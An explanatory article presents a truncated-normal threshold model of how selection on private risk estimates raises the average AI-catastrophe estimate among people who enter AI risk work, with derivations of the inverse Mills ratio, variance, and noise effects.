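# The truncated-normal threshold model of entry into AI risk work

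## The idea and the model

The truncated-normal threshold model is a simple statistical model of how people's opinions about the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction, affect who works on that risk. In the model, people form rough private estimates of the risk, and those whose estimate exceeds some cutoff go to work on it. The average estimate in the field is then higher than the average in the population the field drew from, even if nobody is biased. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because membership of a group depends on the quantity someone wants to measure in it. The mathematics is standard, and economists have used closely related models for decades to study how people sort themselves into jobs.

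An example with ten people shows the effect. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and ten people, each thinking alone, put it at 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 17 and 20%. Their errors cancel, so the estimates average exactly 10%. Suppose also that working on the risk means giving up a better-paid job, and that only people who put the risk above 13% think this is worth doing. The three people with estimates of 14, 17 and 20% join. Their average estimate is 17%, compared with 7% among the seven who stay away.

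A survey of the field would give a figure of 17%, even though none of the ten people tends to exaggerate. The person at 20% overestimated the risk by a lot and joined, while the person at 2% underestimated it by nearly as much, stayed out, and so does not appear in the survey.

If everyone who joins has a higher estimate than everyone who does not, the joiners' average must be above the overall average and the others' average below it, because the overall average is a weighted average of the two groups (0.3 × 17 + 0.7 × 7 = 10). This is true for any distribution of estimates, but the size of the gap depends on how widely the estimates vary and where the cutoff falls. To calculate it, the model assumes that the estimates follow a normal curve.

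### An older argument about AI timelines

A verbal version of the argument dates back to at least 2015, though it concerned dates rather than risks. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, was examining public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, had collected. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median date of 2033 for people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. Grace's *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015) reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did. The dates are now only of historical interest, but the explanation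 AI Impacts offered for the gap is still in use.

According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a person's view of when AI will arrive depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as their general optimism and their reading of technological history. People who start out optimistic, in the sense of expecting rapid progress, are more likely to enter the field, so AI researchers will tend to be optimistic for reasons unrelated to their expertise. The same sorting happens again when some AI researchers move into AGI because they think it feasible soon. Grace added that AGI researchers would be more optimistic "even if they are all reasonable and equally well informed". *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the whole threshold model in a parenthesis about "unbiased but noisy forecasters" of whom only the most optimistic enter a field.

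AI Impacts took the gaps between groups as a probable ceiling on the size of the selection effect. The gap was roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts treated these gaps as a ceiling because several things could be widening them and few obvious ones could be narrowing them. The ceiling is not very firm, since AI Impacts also allowed that expertise could push either way. If better knowledge made AGI researchers more cautious about dates, the selection effect could be larger than the visible gap.

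AI Impacts also conceded that expertise might explain the differences without any selection. Perhaps human-level AI really was close, and the people nearest to the work could see it first. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, was another possible explanation. Grace tried to tell these explanations apart by the shape of the curves. Under the planning fallacy, the AGI researchers' dates might look like the other researchers' dates with every waiting time cut by the same fraction. Under selection, they should look like the early end of the other researchers' dates. Under expertise, they might form a narrower band. All of these roughly fitted the data, which is not surprising with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. The gap of two decades is best read as compatible with selection, not as a measurement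 of it.

Two of AI Impacts' qualifications also apply directly to estimates of risk. First, sorting people into groups by their opinions biases the estimates only when one group supplies most of them, and 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers. Second, the argument applies only to the extent that people rely on personal judgement. The forecaster's temperament has less influence when a forecast follows from an explicit procedure that outsiders can check. Selection into a field is also distinct from selection among the predictions that people publish and among the arguments that get a hearing. AI Impacts (2015) treated the selection of published predictions separately and thought its effect was less than a decade.

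The idea still appears in recent publications. In one sentence of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that selection effects may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, citing the AI Impacts page. The sentence is in a list of limitations that begins by calling the biases of expert surveys well documented. That is too strong for this bias, since expertise could account for the evidence, according to the page they cite. They do not estimate the size of the effect. One respondent to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about the prospect of computers with subjective experience, likewise gave self-selection as a reason to expect higher estimates from specialists in the subject.

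### Normal curves and log-odds

Turning the verbal argument into a calculation requires a way to describe scatter and a scale for measuring risk.

The usual measure of scatter is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the average. For the ten people above, it is about 5.6 percentage points. When many small influences add up to produce a quantity, its values often follow a normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape seen in heights and measurement errors. About 68% of values on this curve lie within one standard deviation of the centre, and about 95% lie within two.

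Every normal curve is a shifted and stretched copy of a single one, the standard normal curve, which has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two symbols describe it. The height of the curve at a point z is

φ(z) = (1/√(2π)) · e^(−z²/2)

and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z, which equals the share of values below z. So Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. The share of values above z is 1 − Φ(z).

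A normal curve fits probabilities badly because it extends without limit in both directions, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that estimates of AI risk had a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 31% of people would then hold a negative probability, which is impossible. A standard deviation of 2 points nearly removes the negative values, but it puts an estimate of 20% at 7.5 standard deviations above the mean, where there would be practically nobody. Real opinions about a small risk cluster near zero with a long tail above, and no choice of standard deviation on the percentage scale gives that shape.

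Log-odds solve the problem. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

x = ln( p/(1 − p) )

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and log-odds of −1.39. A probability of 80% gives log-odds of +1.39, 50% gives 0, and 1% gives −4.60. Log-odds can take any value, so a normal curve on this scale never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds x back to a probability p.

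The log-odds scale also suits the way evidence works. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, new evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Doubling the odds adds 0.69, whether it moves someone from 1% to about 2% or from 50% to 67%. If a person's estimate comes from many roughly independent considerations, each adding or subtracting a little, the total will tend towards a normal curve. This is a reason to expect a rough fit, but not an exact one. If one or two big considerations dominate, such as whether someone thinks human-level AI is possible at all, the distribution across people could have two peaks.

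Researchers who combine forecasts have also long used normal models of experts' log-odds, which *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) traces to French in 1981 and Lindley in 1982. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability aggregation in time-series*, fitted one to forecasts of 166 international political events by more than 2,300 forecasters. In their model, a forecaster's log-odds equal a hidden value, multiplied by a factor for the systematic over- or underconfidence of the forecaster's group, plus a normal error with mean zero. They suggest that momentary optimism or pessimism, false beliefs and other misconceptions could cause the error. Their model is the nearest precedent for the description of opinions here, although it has no cutoff and they did not apply it to AI.

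Averages on the percentage and log-odds scales differ, which can cause confusion later. The ten estimates from the opening example average 10% as percentages, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 8.3%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) treats these as two methods of combining forecasts, linear and logarithmic pooling. With logarithmic pooling, the three joiners average 16.9%, so the selection effect appears on both scales. All averages in the threshold model are averages of log-odds.

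### The model

Let θ stand for the true risk, in log-odds. Each person in some population forms a private estimate x, which equals the true risk plus an error of their own:

x = θ + ε

The errors ε are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise. The larger σ is, the more people disagree. The mean of all the private estimates is the population centre, μ, which equals θ because the errors average zero. A person enters the field if and only if their private estimate x exceeds the cutoff c.

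The event will either happen or not, so its "true risk" needs interpreting. One workable reading comes from Satopää and colleagues, whose hidden value is the probability that follows from all the information available at the time. On that reading, θ is what a perfectly calibrated reasoner with everyone's evidence would conclude, and ε is how far the estimate of one person with partial evidence and imperfect judgement differs from θ.

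What matters for entry is the distance from the centre to the cutoff, measured in units of noise. This is the standardised cutoff,

a = (c − μ)/σ

and the share of the population that enters, the entry fraction, follows at once:

q = 1 − Φ(a)

The entrants' estimates follow a truncated normal distribution. Its curve is the normal curve for the whole population with everything at or below c removed and the rest scaled up by a factor of 1/q, so that the area under it is 1 again. The curve's height is φ((x − μ)/σ) / (σq) at a point x above c, and zero elsewhere. The entrants' shift is the distance from the population centre to the mean of this truncated distribution.

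The threshold model is close in form to a model of collective decisions in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). In that model, any member of a group of well-meaning agents can carry out a project alone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each agent's estimate of the project's value is the true value plus an independent error, and an agent acts if the estimate is positive. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the project's true value is −1, a single agent goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time, but with four agents the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. Bostrom and colleagues stress that the group is biased towards action even though the individual errors are symmetrical. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the value of the goods.

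With a dangerous project, the concern is whether anyone at all crosses the cutoff, so the problem gets worse as the group grows. A research field raises a different concern, which is what its entrants believe on average. Doubling the population doubles the number of entrants but does not change that average, as long as the cutoff stays the same.

The basic model rests on the following assumptions.

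1. There is a single true risk, and everyone is estimating the same thing, that is, the same catastrophe over the same period.
2. Errors average zero across the population, so that its centre coincides with the true risk.
3. On the log-odds scale the errors follow a normal curve, and σ is the same for everybody.
4. One person's error has no bearing on another's. If thousands of people had read the same mistaken book, their errors would have a part in common, and that part would not cancel however large the population.
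5. The population is large enough for its actual averages to lie close to the theoretical ones.
6. People form their estimates before they choose a career, and they act on them as they stand. Nobody moderates an estimate on learning that most others disagree, as careful bidders do in an auction.
7. The estimate alone decides who enters, and c is the same for everyone. This is a hard cutoff.
8. Entry changes nothing afterwards. Nobody revises an estimate after joining, and nobody leaves.

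Several of the model's assumptions are plainly false for people who worry about AI. They read one another's work and argue about it, and they go on learning after they take a job. How much each assumption matters depends on how much of the result it supports. The entrants' average estimate exceeds the population's because of the cutoff, and it would do so with almost any shape of distribution. The claim that the entrants *overestimate the risk* requires a much stronger assumption, that the population is right on average. If the whole population underestimated the risk, the people above the cutoff could easily be closer to the truth than everyone else.

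### Where a cutoff could come from

Why would anyone apply a cutoff to their own beliefs? They need not do so consciously. A simple account of career choice produces one.

Someone is choosing between a job in AI risk and another job. Write p for the probability that this person gives to a catastrophe. Write V for the value that they would place on a year of their own risk work if the catastrophe were otherwise certain, and suppose that the value shrinks in proportion to the risk, so that at probability p the work is worth Vp to them. The other job is better in the remaining respects, such as pay, security and location, by an amount D. The person takes the risk job if

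Vp > D, which is the same as p > D/V

The right-hand side is a cutoff. Log-odds rise with probability, so the condition can also be written as x > c, where c = ln( D/(V − D) ). If V is £100,000 and D is £20,000, the person enters when p is above 20%, and c is ln(20/80), or −1.39. Better pay in risk jobs reduces D and therefore the cutoff. If D falls to £10,000, anyone with p above 10% enters. If D is zero or negative, the risk job is at least as attractive on its other merits, so everyone takes it whatever they believe. Nobody takes it if D is as large as V.

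The comparison has a long history in economics. In 1951 A. D. Roy proposed a model in which workers with different skills choose between occupations. Later authors applied the idea to labour supply, union membership, education and immigration, as *Sharp bounds and testability of a Roy model of STEM major choices* (2017) recounts. Roy's workers compare only earnings. *Role models and revealed gender-specific costs of STEM* (2020) describes an extended version in which a person subtracts a cost, not necessarily monetary, from the payoff in one sector and compares the result with the payoff in the other. The rule Vp > D has the same form.

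In Roy's model, workers differ in skill and tend to sort into occupations where they are productive. In the threshold model, people differ only in their estimates of one common fact. Those who enter have higher estimates than those who stay out but are no better suited to the work. Under the basic assumptions, one person's estimate is higher than another's only because of error.

The model gives a single cutoff whenever the work seems more valuable as the risk seems higher, even if the relation is not linear. The relation could reverse at very high estimates of risk, because a person who thinks catastrophe nearly certain might judge the work hopeless and do something else. Entry would then have an upper limit as well as a lower one. How much this matters depends on how many people hold such extreme views.

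A more serious simplification is that V and D are the same for everybody. In practice, some people care more about the distant future than others, some have better alternatives, and some take a job in AI risk because the technical problems interest them. These differences blur the cutoff but don't remove it, as long as a higher estimate still makes entry more likely. Employers and funders could also partly set the cutoff. If they prefer applicants who take the risk seriously, they select people by the same quantity, and the effect on the field's average is the same.

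### A running example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any survey. If the population centre is 5% (−2.94 in log-odds), the noise is 1.5, and the cutoff is 20% (−1.39), then the standardised cutoff is (−1.39 + 2.94)/1.5, or about 1.04. The entry fraction is therefore 1 − Φ(1.04), or about 15%.

| Symbol | Name | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| x | private estimate | differs from person to person |
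| θ | true risk | −2.94 (5%) |
| μ | population centre | −2.94 (5%) |
| σ | noise | 1.5 |
| c | cutoff | −1.39 (20%) |
| a | standardised cutoff | 1.04 |
| q | entry fraction | 0.15 |

With noise of 1.5, opinions vary widely, with about two thirds of this population holding estimates between 1.2% and 19%, and about 95% between 0.3% and 51%. Half the population lies above the population centre of 5% and half below, but the average estimate is about 10% because the long upper tail pulls it up.

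In the example, the true risk is 5%, and the population as a whole estimates it correctly. About 150 out of 1,000 people enter the field, and their average estimate is near 35%. Only about one entrant in 500 puts the risk above 90%, where a sense of hopelessness might keep people away. About 25 of the 1,000 people put the risk above 50%. All of them clear the cutoff, so about one in six people in the field hold this view, compared with one in 40 in the population.

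## Deriving the entrants' average with the inverse Mills ratio

The average of about 35% in the running example comes from a standard result on truncated normal distributions. The proof is short because the integral involved can be solved exactly. Albagli (2023) goes through it line by line in the lecture notes *Some Useful Results*.

### The derivation

It helps to change the units first. Let z be the distance of a private estimate from the population centre, measured in units of noise:

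z = (x − μ)/σ, so that x = μ + σz

On this scale the population follows the standard normal curve, the cutoff c becomes the standardised cutoff a, and a person enters when z is above a. Write E[x | x > c] for the average of x among the people whose x exceeds c. Since μ and σ are the same for everybody, it is enough to average z among the entrants and then convert back:

E[x | x > c] = μ + σ · E[z | z > a]

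In these units, the height of the entrants' truncated normal curve is φ(z)/(1 − Φ(a)) for z above a, and zero below.

To average a quantity that varies continuously, multiply each value by the height of the curve there and add up the results, which means taking an integral:

E[z | z > a] = (1/(1 − Φ(a))) · ∫ₐ^∞ z φ(z) dz

The area under a normal curve has no simple formula, which is why people look up Φ in tables. The integral here is easier because of the extra z. The curve φ(z) is a constant times e^(−z²/2), and the slope of −z²/2 is −z, so the chain rule gives

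φ′(z) = −z φ(z)

In words, zφ(z) is the rate at which the curve is falling at z. Adding up that rate from a to infinity gives the total fall. The curve starts at height φ(a) and ends at zero, so the total fall is φ(a):

∫ₐ^∞ z φ(z) dz = φ(a)

Dividing by 1 − Φ(a) gives the inverse Mills ratio, λ(a) = φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)), and converting back to log-odds gives the entrants' average:

E[x | x > c] = μ + σλ(a)

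The entrants' shift is therefore B = σλ(a).

The formula gives sensible results in two simple cases. If the cutoff is at the population centre, a is 0 and λ(0) is 0.399/0.5, or about 0.80, so the upper half of the population averages about 0.8 units of noise above the centre. If the cutoff is far below the centre, almost everyone enters, φ(a) is close to 0 and 1 − Φ(a) is close to 1, so the shift is close to 0.

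The proof doesn't use the true risk θ, so the shift would be the same if the whole population were badly wrong about the risk. The exact size of the shift does depend on normality, since the proof uses φ′(z) = −zφ(z), a property of the normal curve.

### The ratio and its values

The inverse Mills ratio is named after John P. Mills, who published a table in *Biometrika* in 1926. For each point on the normal curve, Mills divided the area beyond the point by the curve's height there. The formula for the entrants' average uses the inverse, the height divided by the area. Economists later became familiar with the inverse ratio through James Heckman, who used it to correct regressions run on selected samples.

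The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is also the hazard function of the standard normal distribution, as Greene notes in *Limited Dependent Variables*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook. In the study of lifetimes, a hazard rate is the rate at which things that have lasted to a given age fail at that age. In the threshold model, "lasting" means clearing the cutoff, and λ(a) is the rate at which the field would lose members if the cutoff rose slightly. In the running example λ is about 1.56, so raising the cutoff by a hundredth of a unit of noise, from 20% to about 20.24%, would remove about 1.6% of the entrants.

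Animal breeders call the same number the selection intensity. If a breeder keeps only the best 10% of a herd, the selection intensity is how far the selected animals' average lies above the whole herd's, in standard deviations. A table in Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, part of a breeding textbook, lists it for selected fractions from 0.01% to 50%. The values of λ below come from that table, and a is the matching point on the normal curve.

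| Entry fraction (q) | Standardised cutoff (a) | Inverse Mills ratio (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 |

Anyone who knows what fraction of a population entered can read λ from the right-hand column and multiply it by the noise. They don't need to know the cutoff, because in a normal population the entry fraction determines a.

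### The average and the median in the running example

In the running example a is 1.04, the height φ(a) is 0.233 and the entry fraction is 0.149. Dividing gives λ ≈ 1.56. The breeders' table has 1.554 for a selected fraction of 15%, which agrees. The shift is then

B = 1.5 × 1.56 ≈ 2.33 log-odds

Adding 2.33 to the population centre of −2.94 gives the entrants an average log-odds of −0.61, which converts to a probability of about 35%. The shift multiplies the odds by about 10, from 1:19 at the population centre to roughly 1:1.8 among the entrants.

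The median is different. Half the entrants lie above their own median, so the share of the *population* above it must be half the entry fraction. If m is the entrants' median, then

1 − Φ((m − μ)/σ) = q/2

In the example, q/2 is about 7.5%. The standard normal curve has 7.5% of its area above 1.44, so the median m is −2.94 + 1.5 × 1.44 = −0.78, which corresponds to about 31%. The median is below the average because the entrants' curve starts abruptly at the cutoff, where it is highest, and has a long tail above.

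Surveys often report medians, which are practical here because, unlike averages, they don't depend on which scale the researcher uses. Converting log-odds to probabilities keeps everyone in the same order, so the same person is in the middle on both scales, and the entrants' median is 31% either way.

The same reasoning can be used in reverse, to estimate a population's average from a selected group. Greene takes a 1987 newspaper report about Americans with household incomes of at least $100,000, who averaged $142,000 and made up 2% of households. He assumes that the logarithm of income follows a normal curve, finds the centre and standard deviation that fit these figures, and calculates an average income for all households of $25,554. The official figure was about $25,000. That is impressive for so little information, though it is a single case. The calculation also needed the 2% figure,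 because many combinations of centre and standard deviation would have fitted the $142,000 average equally well.

### Why entrants agree with one another

The cutoff also changes how much people in the field disagree. The usual measure is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which equals the average of z² minus the square of the average of z. Using φ′(z) = −zφ(z) again, with integration by parts, gives

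E[z² | z > a] = 1 + aλ

where λ is short for λ(a). Subtracting λ² and converting back to the original units gives the variance of the entrants' estimates:

Var[x | x > c] = σ²[1 − λ(λ − a)]

Greene stresses that λ(λ − a) is between 0 and 1 for every cutoff. It is positive because λ is the average of values that all exceed a, so λ also exceeds a. It is below 1 because the variance of values that differ from one another is positive. The entrants' estimates therefore vary less than the population's, whatever the cutoff.

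In the running example, λ(λ − a) is 1.56 × 0.52, or about 0.81, so 19% of the variance remains and the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.66. The middle half of the population has estimates between 1.9% and 12.6%, and the odds at the top are about 7.6 times the odds at the bottom. Among entrants, the middle half ranges from 25% to 43%, and the odds differ by a factor of only 2.3.

Under the basic model's assumptions, members of the field broadly agree that the risk is substantial because the people who would have disagreed work elsewhere. A visitor might take this agreement as a sign that the members had all seen the same strong evidence, which the model assumes they have not.

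The result depends on the scale. The middle half of the entrants spans 19 percentage points and the middle half of the population spans 11, so on that scale the entrants disagree more. A survey that reports its spread in percentage points may therefore show no narrowing.

### Bounds on the ratio

The formula for the variance also yields a pair of limits on λ that are useful whenever an exact value would get in the way. For any positive a,

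a < λ(a) < a + 1/a

The lower limit holds because the average of values above a is above a. For the upper limit, dividing λ(λ − a) < 1 by λ gives λ − a < 1/λ. Since λ is larger than a, 1/λ is smaller than 1/a, so λ − a < 1/a. Dümbgen (2010), in *Bounding Standard Gaussian Tail Probabilities*, credits these limits to Gordon (1941). Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, uses them in a proof about a simple model of memory in neural networks.

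Multiplying by σ and adding μ turns them into limits on the entrants' average:

c < E[x | x > c] < c + σ/a

The average entrant is always above the cutoff, but by less than σ/a. In the running example, this puts the entrants' average between 20% and 51%, a range too wide to be very informative. The limits are much tighter when the cutoff is far above the mean. At an entry fraction of 0.1%, they put λ between 3.09 and 3.41, and the true value is 3.37.

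Both limits are the first stages of an expression known as Laplace's continued fraction:

λ(a) = a + 1/(a + 2/(a + 3/(a + …)))

Successive stages of the continued fraction give values that are alternately too low and too high. Lee, in *On Laplace Continued Fraction for the Normal Integral*, calls it by far the best approximation when a is above 3. It converges slowly closer to the centre. In the running example, two further stages only narrow the range for λ to between 1.38 and 1.68.

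For moderate cutoffs there are better formulas. Dümbgen's review includes a limit due to Sampford in 1953 and adds a new one. Rearranged for λ, they are

(3a + √(a² + 8))/4 < λ(a) < ((π − 1)a + √(a² + 2π))/π

In the running example, a = 1.04, so λ lies between 1.53 and 1.57 and the entrants' average between 34% and 36%. A pocket calculator is enough to work out these bounds, without a table of the normal curve.

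### The people who stay out

The same proof gives the average of everyone at or below the cutoff. The integral of zφ(z) now runs from minus infinity up to a. The curve starts at zero and ends at height φ(a), so the integral is −φ(a), and the area to divide by is Φ(a):

E[x | x ≤ c] = μ − σφ(a)/Φ(a)

In the running example, the downward shift is 1.5 × 0.233/0.851, or about 0.41 log-odds. The people who stay out average −3.35 log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 3.4%. The breeders' table gives the same shift. It stops at 50%, so for a larger fraction p, the reader looks up the value for 1 − p and multiplies it by (1 − p)/p. For the 85% who stay out, that is 1.554 × 15/85, or 0.27 standard deviations of the noise, which equals 0.41 log-odds.

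The two shifts cancel when each is weighted by the size of its group. The entrants are a fraction q of the population and their average lies σφ(a)/q above the centre, so their weighted shift is σφ(a). The others are a fraction 1 − q and their average lies σφ(a)/(1 − q) below the centre, so their weighted shift is −σφ(a). In the example, the weighted shifts are +0.35 and −0.35. Because the weighted shifts are equal in size, the smaller group's average lies further from the centre.

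The smaller group is always less representative. The average of the 15% who enter is 2.33 log-odds from the centre, nearly six times as far as the average of the 85% who do not. If the population is right about the risk, as the basic model assumes, the outsiders' average of 3.4% is a much better guide to the true 5% than the field's 35%. This is because the outsiders are the larger group, not because they are wiser. If 85% of the population had entered, the field would have been the better guide.

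In an online discussion of why skilled general forecasters gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than AI specialists did, one commenter suggested that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become AI safety experts. Another replied that selection "cuts both ways", because forecasters who put the risk above 1% might already have become safety researchers, leaving behind the forecasters with low estimates.

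The reply is right about the direction, but the size of the effect depends on how many people left. If safety researchers and forecasters come from one pool like the running example's, and those above 20% go into safety, the remaining forecasters average 3.4% instead of 5%. That distortion is small compared with the one among safety researchers. With the reply's 1% cutoff, the distortion is larger among the forecasters. About 86% of the pool would go into safety and average about 7%, while the remaining forecasters would average about 0.5%. It is hard to believe that six in seven potential forecasters changed careers this way, so the effect on forecasters is probably the smaller of the two. It could still be larger than the formula implies if forecasters avoid AI risk for other reasons connected with their low estimates.

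### People who refuse to build AI

The downward shift matters more for the people who build AI. Some people who think advanced AI is dangerous refuse to help develop it, and others urge them to refuse. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay critical of this advice, argues that if everyone worried about the risk withdrew from mainstream AI research, the remaining experts would agree that the risk is not real and tell governments that no pause or regulation was necessary.

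In the model, people whose risk estimates are above a cutoff refuse to build AI. Suppose the cutoff is 20% and potential AI developers have the same population centre and noise as in the running example. The formula for people at or below the cutoff then gives an average of 3.4% for the builders. The average is the same if only one in ten people below the cutoff becomes a builder, as long as that choice is unrelated to their views on risk.

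A fall from 5% to 3.4% is well short of a consensus that the risk is not real. The builders' standard deviation is 1.2, not much below the population's 1.5, and nearly one in five of them would still put the risk above 10%. People would have to refuse at much lower estimates of the risk to produce anything like the unanimity the essay warns of. A reply beneath the essay restates its point in a milder form that is closer to the formula's result: leading AI companies would still exist, but a smaller fraction of their staff would care about the risk.

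The essay also contains evidence that the sorting is far from complete. The most prominent signatories of a well-known public statement on AI risk, according to the essay, had themselves advanced AI's capabilities, and the essay predicts that people who take the risk very seriously will build the first AGI. A sharp cutoff at a low estimate of the risk would have kept such people out. But the essay is partly about influence, which averages do not measure. If the few people who refuse would have become leading researchers, their absence could affect public debate more than a small change in the average suggests.

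Refusal also complicates comparisons between AI risk workers and AI builders, because it may have lowered the builders' average. If so, the builders are not a neutral reference group for measuring how far the risk workers' estimates have shifted. With a cutoff of 20% for both decisions, the risk workers average 35% and the builders 3.4%. The odds differ by a factor of about 16, of which a factor of about 10 comes from the risk workers' upward shift and a factor of about 1.5 from the builders' downward shift.

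## How the shift changes with the amount of noise

If people's estimates were more scattered than in the running example, the entrants' average would be higher. How much higher depends on what stays fixed while the noise changes. A field might have a limited number of jobs, which fixes the fraction of people who enter, or it might take everyone who clears a fixed cutoff. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) separates the same two cases for any kind of selection that relies on imperfect assessments.

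### A fixed number of jobs or a fixed cutoff

Suppose there are jobs for 15% of the population, and the people with the highest estimates fill them. Because the entry fraction is fixed, λ stays at 1.56 whatever the noise, so the shift σλ is proportional to σ. Doubling the noise variance therefore multiplies the shift by √2, or about 1.41. In the running example, this raises σ from 1.5 to 2.12 and the shift from 2.33 to 3.30, so the entrants' average rises from 35% to 59%. The same proportionality holds for any distribution, normal or not, as long as more noise multiplies every distance from the centre by the same factor.

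To keep the entry fraction at 15%, the cutoff has to rise with the noise. If σ went from 1.5 to 2, the cutoff would have to rise from 20% to about 30%. In the earlier comparison of two jobs, where a year of risk work was worth up to £100,000 to a person, the other job's advantage would have to grow from £20,000 to about £30,000. Competition could cause this, since employers with more applicants per job can pay less.

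If pay and conditions stay as they are, the cutoff stays at 20% and the number of entrants changes. Doubling the variance then raises the shift from 2.33 to 2.79, an increase of 20% rather than 41%, and the entrants' average is 46%. The table compares the two cases in the running example.

| Noise (σ) | Entry fraction, cutoff fixed at 20% | Shift | Entrants' average | Cutoff, entry fraction fixed at 15% | Shift | Entrants' average |
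|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09% | 1.70 | 22% | 8% | 0.78 | 10% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 1.99 | 28% | 13% | 1.56 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 2.33 | 35% | 20% | 2.33 | 35% |
| 2 | 22% | 2.70 | 44% | 30% | 3.11 | 54% |

With a fixed cutoff, quadrupling the noise from 0.5 to 2 raises the shift by about 60% but multiplies the number of entrants by nearly 240. A real field probably falls between the two cases, because funding responds to the number of people who want to enter, but not immediately or completely.

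Lu and Smits study the average true value of the people selected, which can move in the opposite direction from their average estimate. Suppose a school admits the 15% of applicants with the highest exam scores, and applicants' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. With a perfect exam, the admitted pupils average 1.55 above the mean in both score and ability. If the exam has independent error with the same standard deviation, their average score rises to 2.20 while their average ability falls to 1.10. Lu and Smits prove that more noise never raises the average true value when the selection rate is fixed. More noise can raise it when the threshold is fixed, but if true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, this happens only when a noise-free assessment would have admitted more than about 80% of people. In the threshold model, everybody is estimating the same true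 risk, so noise changes the estimates but there are no differences in true value for it to obscure.

### The rate of change with a fixed cutoff

When the cutoff is fixed, σ affects the shift B = σλ(a) directly and also through a = (c − μ)/σ, which gets closer to zero as σ grows. The derivative therefore requires the slope of λ. The slope of φ(a) is −aφ(a) and the slope of 1 − Φ(a) is −φ(a), so the quotient rule gives

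λ′(a) = λ(λ − a)

This is the same expression that appeared in the formula for the variance of the entrants' estimates. Since a changes at the rate −a/σ as σ grows, the product and chain rules give

dB/dσ = λ + σ · λ(λ − a) · (−a/σ) = λ[1 − a(λ − a)]

The shift grows with noise if the bracket is positive, which requires a(λ − a) < 1. When a is positive, this follows from the upper limit on λ in the previous section, λ < a + 1/a. When a is zero or negative, the condition also holds, because λ − a is positive and the product is therefore at most zero.

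A lemma in Lu and Smits's supplementary material covers every cutoff in one step. Consider how far each entrant lies above the cutoff, z − a, and average the square of that distance:

E[(z − a)² | z > a] = (1 + aλ) − 2aλ + a² = 1 − a(λ − a)

The average of a square is positive unless every value is zero. The bracket is therefore positive, so more noise always raises the entrants' average.

The derivative expands to λ − aλ(λ − a). The first term, λ, is the rate at which the shift would grow if the entry fraction were fixed. The term aλ(λ − a) measures the effect of changes in who enters. When the cutoff is above the population centre, extra noise moves some people from just below the cutoff to just above it, and these newcomers lower the field's average because they enter at the bottom of its range.

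In the running example, increasing σ from 1.5 to 1.6 raises the existing entrants' estimates by an average of about 0.16 log-odds. It also increases the number of entrants by roughly a tenth. The newcomers' estimates are near the cutoff, about 0.78 log-odds below the field's average, so they lower that average by about 0.08. The net increase in the average is about 0.07.

If the cutoff is below the centre, a is negative and the change in membership has the opposite effect. Extra noise moves more people below the cutoff than above it, so the field shrinks and loses its lowest estimates, which raises the average further.

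The shift also grows faster as noise increases. Its second derivative in σ is (c − μ)²/σ³ times the second derivative of λ. Gasull and Utzet (2013) prove in *Gaussian Mills ratio is completely monotone* that λ is strictly convex (its graph bends upwards) when a is zero or more. In the running example, dB/dσ is 0.48 at σ = 0.5, 0.66 at σ = 1, 0.72 at σ = 1.5 and 0.75 at σ = 2.

### Very large and very small noise

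As the noise grows without limit, a approaches zero and λ approaches λ(0) = √(2/π), or about 0.80. The slope of λ at zero is λ(0)², or about 0.64. For large σ, these two numbers give

B ≈ 0.80σ + 0.64(c − μ)

The cutoff adds only a constant to the approximate shift, 0.99 in the running example. At σ = 4 the approximation gives a shift of 4.18, and the exact value is 4.25. The entrants' risk estimates would then average about 79%, and 35% of the population would enter, a share that approaches one half as σ grows. But σ = 4 describes an odd population, in which a third of people put the risk below 1% and nearly a quarter put it above 50%.

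Pinelis (2015), in *Exact bounds on the inverse Mills ratio and its derivatives*, shows that λ(a) is less than a + √(2/π) for every positive a. Multiplying by σ and adding μ turns this into a ceiling on the entrants' average:

E[x | x > c] < c + 0.80σ

When the cutoff is above the centre, the field's average exceeds the cutoff by at most 0.80 units of noise. In the running example, this limits the average to 45%, compared with the true figure of 35%.

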